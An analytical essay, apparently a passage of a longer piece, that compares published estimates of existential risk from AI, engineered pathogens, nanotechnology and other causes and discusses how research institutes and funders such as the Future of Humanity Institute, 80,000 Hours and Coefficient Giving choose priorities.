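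Ord's figure for AI risk is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figure for AI is about five times their figure for nuclear war. Hadshar is therefore wrong to say that they agree on a ratio of roughly ten to one. They also disagree about whether nuclear war or engineered pandemics are more dangerous. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 33 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put the risk from nuclear war at seven times the risk from engineered pathogens.

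### How nanotechnology lost its place

In 2008, the Oxford respondents gave molecular nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction, the same as superintelligent AI, and gave a nanotechnology accident a 0.5% chance. But they gave the weapons a 25% chance of killing at least a million people before 2100, compared with 10% for AI.

Pamlin and Armstrong gave nanotechnology a probability of only 0.01% in 2015, but that was 100 times their figure for synthetic biology. In 2020 Ord didn't estimate nanotechnology separately, but included it in "other" human-caused risks, along with dystopias, contamination from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. He gave the whole group a probability of 1 in 50.

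The tournament's summary of risks doesn't name nanotechnology, though participants' arguments mention "nanobots" as one of the ways an AI might kill people. Superforecasters' median estimates for the named causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% estimate for the total. Medians don't have to add up, and the organisers asked for the total separately, but the risk from nanotechnology is presumably part of the difference.

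Nobody showed between the Oxford survey and the later lists that Drexler's molecular factories were impossible. But at the time of the survey, the factories still had prominent advocates among people who studied catastrophic risk, and the people who made the later lists had mostly turned to other subjects. A technology's high rank on such a list can therefore reflect what the respondents have been reading. The same could be true of AI, though AI has advanced far beyond what most of these forecasters expected, while molecular factories have barely advanced.

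### Why surveillance and enhancement rarely get a number

Several people at the Oxford conference added totalitarian world government as a danger missing from the survey, but Sandberg and Bostrom report no probability for it. Pamlin and Armstrong discussed bad global governance and concluded that nobody could quantify its chance of causing permanent collapse. Ord included dystopia in his broader 1 in 50 estimate and did not give it a separate probability. Caplan guessed the probability of a thousand-year world government, but there are very few other estimates to compare with his.

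One reason is that forecasters need an outcome that a judge can check. A judge in 2100 could count deaths, but couldn't establish that a regime would never fall, even if it had ruled the world for 50 years. Respondents would also have to agree on how much freedom people must lose before a government counts as a dystopia.

Surveillance also more often contributes to a disaster than is one in itself. It could help a ruler keep power after an AI-enabled coup, and a forecaster might count that outcome under AI, under politics or not at all. The 2026 summit survey partly avoids this problem by asking about permanent human disempowerment, but it combines this with extinction and doesn't separate the causes.

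Human enhancement has no probability estimate because hardly anyone can describe how it would kill billions of people. Its largest effects might be good, and surveys of catastrophe don't measure good effects. The Oxford respondents gave mixed policy advice on enhancing cognition, with some wanting to avoid funding new technologies and others wanting crash programmes.

### Who answers, and how the question is worded

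None of these groups is a representative sample of informed people. Sandberg and Bostrom call their survey informal and advise taking it "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would raise the medians if some of the blanks meant zero. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has promoted concern about AI for years. The 2026 summit drew people who had already chosen to work on existential risk, yet their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

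Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen each other's estimates. Ten people who repeat Ord's 10% provide much less evidence than ten who reach it separately.

The wording of the question may matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as 1 in a million, rather than percentages, their estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be far larger than the difference between those two groups.

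The estimates are also hard to compare because they define the outcome differently. Ord's figures include permanent tyranny, while the tournament counts fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. One AI safety researcher who commented on the summit survey put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague that such a takeover would eventually lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly 9%, so his views could appear as 35% in a table of takeover risk and 9% in a table of extinction risk.

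A pandemic caused by an AI could count as either an AI risk or a biological one. Tournament participants listed bioweapons among the ways AI might kill everyone. Suppose that 1 percentage point of the risk Ord estimates comes from an AI using an engineered pathogen, and that he counted it under both headings. The combined risk is then 12.3% rather than 13.3%. AI is 4.3 times as dangerous as pathogens if the shared point is counted as AI risk, and 2.7 times as dangerous if it is counted as biological risk. Better DNA screening might reduce the shared risk under either label.

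### Ord's figures and their critics

Ord explained his AI figure in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future:

**0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1**

He defends the 50% as close to what AI experts and the public say in surveys. The 20% rests mainly on the difficulty safety researchers report, and it matters more to the disagreement. Someone who accepted his 50% but put the chance of losing control at only 1% would get 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' estimate of extinction.

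His figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his figure for natural ones. Like Snyder-Beattie, he points to humanity's long survival and to the difference between natural diseases and designed ones. He attributes little of the 1 in 30 risk to research laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, because those viruses would still resemble natural ones.

Fodor objects that an extinction-level pandemic requires five conditions: a suitable pathogen must be possible, it must be within reach of technology, somebody must make and release it, public health measures must fail, and medicine must fail. Listing them separately makes the assumptions visible, but small changes in each probability compound, as they do in Sandberg and Nelson's model of attacks. If each condition has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the result is 0.001%. At 30% each, it is 0.24%, which is 243 times as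 high. Fodor says that nobody should take his estimates very seriously.

Ord says his figures show the right order of magnitude but could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird, who admires Ord's book, finds this too confident and wonders whether the figures could be off by a factor of ten to fifty. He also can't tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned" AI includes two further threats Ord mentions, a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and deliberate misuse of powerful AI.

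Defending these estimates as only orders of magnitude is reasonable when comparing AI with asteroids, which Ord puts at 1 in a million, but it doesn't settle whether AI or pathogens are more dangerous. If his AI figure is three times too high and his pathogen figure three times too low, pathogens are three times as dangerous as AI. If the errors are reversed, AI is 27 times as dangerous as pathogens.

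*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues more broadly that such numbers shouldn't guide governments at all. I find this persuasive as an objection to a law that depends on whether the risk is 1% or 3%. But a funder with one budget still has to judge which danger is larger, even if nobody writes that judgement down as a percentage.

The threat at the top of an uncertain ranking tends to be there partly because its risk was overestimated. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies this idea, known as the optimiser's curse, to existential risks. Suppose threat A has a true risk of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%. If someone overestimates A eightfold and gets B about right, A will rank first at 2%. The effect is strongest for poorly understood threats, because estimates of their risk have larger errors.

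In titotal's simulation, a researcher estimates the risk from 100 threats and is within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The researcher typically overestimates the threat they rank highest by a factor of about 60,000. If Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI were 50,000 times too high, the real risk would be 1 in 500,000.

The direction of this correction is right, but its size depends on assumptions that nobody can check. The simulation draws true risks from a distribution in which large ones are very rare, so the worst of 100 threats typically has a true risk of only about 1 in 70,000. Someone with good independent reasons to worry about AI wouldn't start from that distribution. titotal says the result is highly uncertain and could be too high or too low by orders of magnitude.

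Very small estimates have the opposite problem. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that an argument for a tiny risk may be less reliable than the number it produces. The full risk has two parts:

**risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)**

A small chance of error changes a low estimate proportionally more than a high one. If there is a 2% chance that the superforecasters' reasoning behind their 0.01% estimate for engineered pathogens is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is Ord's 3.3%, the total becomes about 0.08%, eight times their estimate. If there is a 2% chance that Ord's reasoning about AI is wrong and the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, his 10% falls only to 9.8%.

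Some superforecasters may already have allowed for this. If they didn't, the 38-fold gap between their estimates for AI and pathogens is probably too wide, and correcting for the optimiser's curse would narrow it further.

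## How an institute can choose among them

Even if everyone agreed that AI was the largest risk, an institute with money for one more researcher might do more good by hiring a biologist. The size of a risk doesn't show how much one more person can reduce it. If thousands of people already work on the largest danger and a few dozen work on a smaller one, a newcomer may be able to do more good by working on the smaller one.

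### The value of the next pound

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares problems on three measures:

- **Importance** is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- **Tractability** is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort they put into it.
- **Neglectedness** is how little effort the problem already gets.

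With suitable units, the three multiply to give the good that an extra pound does:

**(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % rise in effort) × (% rise in effort ÷ extra £) = good done ÷ extra £**

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of effort in a field with many different problems produces about the same amount of progress. American drug approvals fit this law, since their rate has stayed roughly steady while research spending has grown exponentially.

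Let *V* be the value of solving a problem, *D* the share that each doubling solves, and *R* the amount people already spend on it. The share solved is then *D* × log₂*R* plus a constant. The slope of log₂*R* is 1 ÷ (*R* × ln 2), so

**value of the next pound = V × D ÷ (R × ln 2)**

Since ln 2 (about 0.69) is the same for every problem, a funder can rank problems by *V* × *D* ÷ *R* alone. The table applies the formula to invented figures.

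| | AI | Engineered pathogens | Engineered pathogens, with more existing spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of that risk removed by doubling the effort | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Existing yearly spending | £800 million | £200 million | £500 million |
| Fall in risk from the next £1 million | 1 in 139,000 | 1 in 69,000 | 1 in 173,000 |

AI is four times as dangerous as pathogens here, but in the second column the next million pounds does twice as much good if spent on biology. The last column changes only the existing spending on biology, from £200 million to £500 million, and the next million then does a quarter more good if spent on AI.

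In the first case, biology would keep its advantage only until its budget reached £400 million. At that point, the next pound would do equal good in either field. From there, a funder should spend in proportion to *V* × *D*, which means £2 on AI for every £1 on biology.

### Where the formula can mislead

How neglected a problem looks depends on what people count as spending. 80,000 Hours puts funding for preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year and says climate change gets about 500 times as much. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says only that climate change gets more than ten times as much. Both statements can be true, but taking "ten times" literally would make pandemics look 50 times less neglected, relative to climate change, than the 500-fold figure does.

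Narrow problems also tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more promising than global health as a whole because it is one of the best health problems to work on. Similarly, someone could make biology score higher than AI by comparing only biology's most promising part, such as mirror bacteria, with all of AI.

Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts from a baseline problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if effort doubles. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, to reach the same chance. Few solvable problems need that much more effort, so dismissing AI safety as hopeless requires a specific reason.

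The argument assumes logarithmic returns, which don't always hold. A commenter points out that raising the budget for a Covid-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal. Returns on stockpiling respirators are roughly constant, since the ten-millionth respirator protects a worker about as well as the first. The assumption also fails for problems that nobody knows how to tackle. Molecular nanotechnology may be neglected partly because outsiders can do little until someone builds a machine that works.

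Returns may also diminish more slowly in new fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study in which the number of leading contributors to a young field grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If progress follows that pattern, quadrupling the effort halves the value of the next pound, whereas under the logarithmic rule it cuts that value by three-quarters. Research on mirror life or AI-enabled coups could therefore put more money to good use than the logarithmic rule suggests.

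### When to do the work, and who should do it

Whether work is more valuable early or late depends on the kind of work. Ord (2014) argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that people are "nearsighted" about distant dangers. A researcher might spend ten years on AI safety and then learn that another risk mattered more, or that other people would have done the work anyway. He thought specialised research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

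Recruiting people, raising money, building skills and correcting a movement's direction all gain from an early start. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment might produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that has to go through many successive stages also needs to begin early, but he was less sure how early.

Ord therefore recommended doing more of this groundwork in the next decade and more research on specific risks in later decades. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. That decade is now over, and 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) treats artificial general intelligence by 2030 as a real possibility. By Ord's reasoning, the case for working directly on AI is now much stronger. His original advice still suits nanotechnology, but it was always less suited to pathogens,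 because that danger already exists.

A commenter on Ord's essay added that people should consider their comparative advantage. Suppose a biologist can produce ten units of useful work a year on pathogens or four on AI, and a philosopher can produce three on either. If a unit of AI work does 1.5 times as much good as a unit of pathogen work, the biologist would do 10 units of good on pathogens or 6 on AI, and the philosopher would do 3 or 4.5. The biologist should work on pathogens and the philosopher on AI, even though the biologist is better at both.

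How well the work suits an institute's staff can matter as much as which problem it chooses. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median person. An institute staffed by philosophers therefore shouldn't open a virology laboratory just because biology has the highest score.

### Finding a crucial consideration

A *crucial consideration* is an idea or fact that radically changes which course of action looks best. Sandberg compares it to realising that one has been holding the map upside down. His example is a 2003 paper by Bostrom, which argues that someone who wants to create as much value as possible should put safety ahead of speed. The universe contains vast resources that could support good lives, so it seems urgent to spread into space as fast as possible. But a short delay would lose only a tiny fraction of those resources,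 while a catastrophe on Earth would lose all of them.

Suppose an institute's current programme does 100 units of good, and a search costing one-tenth of its budget has a 5% chance of finding a programme five times as good. Searching gives an expected 0.9 × (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 500) = 108 units, so it is worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if the chance of success were below about 2.8%.

An institute comparing these risks might reverse its priorities after considering whether AI will drive the other technologies and which of them should arrive first. But its grants may tie it to the old programme, so it may be unable to act on what it learns. A later discovery could also reverse the new priorities.

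### What the Future of Humanity Institute chose

The Future of Humanity Institute shows how hard it can be to follow such a rule. On its first website, in October 2005, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects" and would study how technology might change human beings and the human condition. Sandberg's history is the main source for what happened next. He worked at the institute and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. Oxford's philosophy faculty might well tell the story differently.

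Human enhancement came first, largely because of a grant. From 2006 to 2008 the institute took part in ENHANCE, an EU-funded project, and studied ways to improve thinking. The subject suited an institute interested in changing the human condition. But it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they had to do the work the grant required while trying to keep time for questions they cared about more. Sandberg quotes a complaint that the shortage of unrestricted money forced the institute to do less relevant work, which private donors might then hold against it.

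The institute gradually developed three main interests: enhancement and other technologies that could change the human condition, global catastrophic and existential risks, and how to reason about such uncertain subjects. AI was still only one of several topics at the institute's 2008 conference on catastrophic risk.

By 2010 the work on cognitive enhancement was ending. Sandberg explains that enhancement seemed likely to have little effect over the following years compared with AI and catastrophic risk, and that the academic debate had settled into fixed positions, so another paper would have added little. These are good reasons to stop under the marginal rule. However, ENHANCE had also finished by then, so leaving the subject no longer meant giving up that grant.

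The turn to AI looks more like a choice on the merits. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, and hired technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Most mainstream thinkers didn't expect rapid progress in AI at the time, so the institute was hardly following a trend. The later growth of its AI work is weaker evidence of independent judgement, because by 2015 its researchers were receiving $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants.

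Funding still influenced other work. Between 2013 and 2016 the insurer Amlin gave £0.9 million for research on whether insurers were taking a shared risk by relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg calls this work useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later passed it on to others.

In 2016 the institute published three criteria for choosing questions. A question had to be critically important for humanity's future and unduly neglected, and the institute needed some idea of how to answer it or at least gain a useful insight into it. These are close to importance, neglectedness and tractability, but the last criterion also depends on what the institute's own staff could do.

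Open Philanthropy's grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018 gave researchers much more freedom and let them set up their own groups. The institute's biosafety team advised policymakers and studied laboratory accidents and potential attackers. In early 2020 the team noticed the coronavirus outbreak and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, enough to study pathogens without abandoning AI.

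By then, university rules limited the institute more than money did. Sandberg says much of the £13.3 million remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process appointments and later froze hiring. Appointing senior people from outside philosophy was nearly impossible. One administrator counted 308 emails about getting a single small grant paid into the institute's account, after the funder and the university had approved it. The AI governance team, the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 to escape these restrictions.

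According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg accepts some of the blame, saying the institute put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

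The closure therefore shows that more funding can be worthless if nobody is allowed to spend it. It doesn't show that the institute had chosen the wrong subjects.

### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has published figures that show how far AI has moved ahead. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these commitments:

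| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the AI work in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It says it increased the funding because the situation requires speed. Its call for biosecurity proposals lists mirror bacteria and viruses engineered with AI tools among the possible new threats.

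An increase from $168 million to $1 billion is about sixfold. If returns are logarithmic and the whole field has grown at the same rate, an extra dollar for AI safety now does about one-sixth as much good as it did in 2024, unless the danger has grown or the research has become easier. In 2026 this one funder may spend as much on AI safety as the whole world spends each year on preventing engineered pandemics, which 80,000 Hours puts at $1–2 billion. AI safety could still deserve more money, but neglect is now a weaker reason to fund it.

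80,000 Hours ranks loss of control over AI first, AI-enabled power grabs second and catastrophic pandemics third. Its reasons for ranking AI so high are the technology's possible effects, its rapid progress and the small number of people working on its risks. It estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on them. In 2025 it replaced its entry on stable totalitarianism with the one on power grabs, so much of the danger from surveillance now falls under AI. Neither molecular nanotechnology nor human enhancement is on its main list.

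Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which began in 2012 as a sister institute to the one in Oxford, has kept a wider range, studying environmental and nuclear dangers as well as AI and biology. The Future of Life Institute funds research and also campaigns. It has long worked on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, but in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which made it far less dependent on other funders.

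80,000 Hours calls Forethought the clearest current example of an organisation doing macrostrategy research on AI. Forethought published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper on the many problems that very rapid AI progress could cause. Bostrom now works at his own Macrostrategy Research Initiative. His recent papers on the timing of superintelligence and on digital minds suggest that AI is his main subject there too.

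### One subject or several

The marginal rule has different implications for a small institute and a large funder. If ten researchers join a field of 10,000, they increase its size by only 0.1% and barely change the value of adding another researcher. Diminishing returns give them little reason to divide themselves between several fields. They may also work better on one subject, because they can share knowledge and check each other's work. A funder that spends $1 billion a year can use up the best opportunities in a field, so it has a much stronger reason to spread its money.

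Uncertainty alone isn't a good reason for an institute to spread its staff across several technologies. If AI work has the higher expected value, moving half the staff to biology lowers the expected total, even though it makes a complete waste of effort less likely. The chance to learn something that changes everyone else's priorities can justify moving a few people.

When a small organisation concentrates on one technology, its knowledge of the others can go out of date. 80,000 Hours has focused on AI since April 2025 and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems. It admits that its views on those problems are unlikely to stay current, and calls its focus on AI "a significant bet". The bet may well be right, but it makes it harder for the organisation to notice if another danger becomes more serious than AI.

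A small institute could reasonably put most of its staff on one or two subjects where they have an advantage, and set aside perhaps a tenth of its budget to test that choice. For most institutes, those subjects are now AI, biology or both. One person could probably follow nanotechnology for several organisations, since separate teams would mostly read the same material.

### Who sets the priorities?

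Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp, then at the Cambridge centre, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates research on existential risk. As they describe it, this approach combines the hope of a vast technological future with a moral outlook that most people don't share, and uses both to decide which dangers matter. They also warn that it can encourage dangerous remedies, such as extreme surveillance.

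"Democratising Risk", a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, calls for researchers to study how a catastrophe might happen separately from what sort of future would be best. It also calls for a more diverse field, better methods of risk assessment and democratic control over policy recommendations. When Cremer announced the paper online, she wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it, partly for fear of losing funding.

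The institutions are closely connected. 80,000 Hours uses the framework that Coefficient Giving created with help from staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, and it draws on advice from Coefficient Giving and Forethought when it ranks problems. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, became the Future of Humanity Institute's most important funder. Much of the money that Coefficient Giving directs still comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which just over $200 million came from donors other than their foundation, Good Ventures.

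80,000 Hours makes three arguments that answer part of this criticism, though it wasn't writing about Cremer and Kemp. The first is that people who refuse to compare problems still prioritize some over others, but without thinking about it. This is true, but it doesn't show that the people now making the comparison are the right ones.

It also says that its advice leaves most of the world's effort unchanged, so it looks for gaps left by governments and other charities. That is a good defence of a careers website or a small institute, since academics choose their own subjects all the time. The defence is weaker for a funder whose grants can shape an entire field, and weaker still for a proposal to ban a technology or monitor everyone on Earth.

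80,000 Hours's best reply is that AI and biological risks would plausibly remain its top priorities even if it ignored future generations, provided that transformative AI could arrive by 2030, because both threaten people alive today. So worrying about these risks doesn't require techno-utopian beliefs.

Values can still change the size of AI's lead. In the superforecasters' estimates, the ratio of AI risk to engineered-pathogen risk is about 14 times as large for extinction as for a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Experts in AI or virology have no special authority to choose which of those outcomes to prevent, so Cremer and Kemp's case for involving more people is strongest here.
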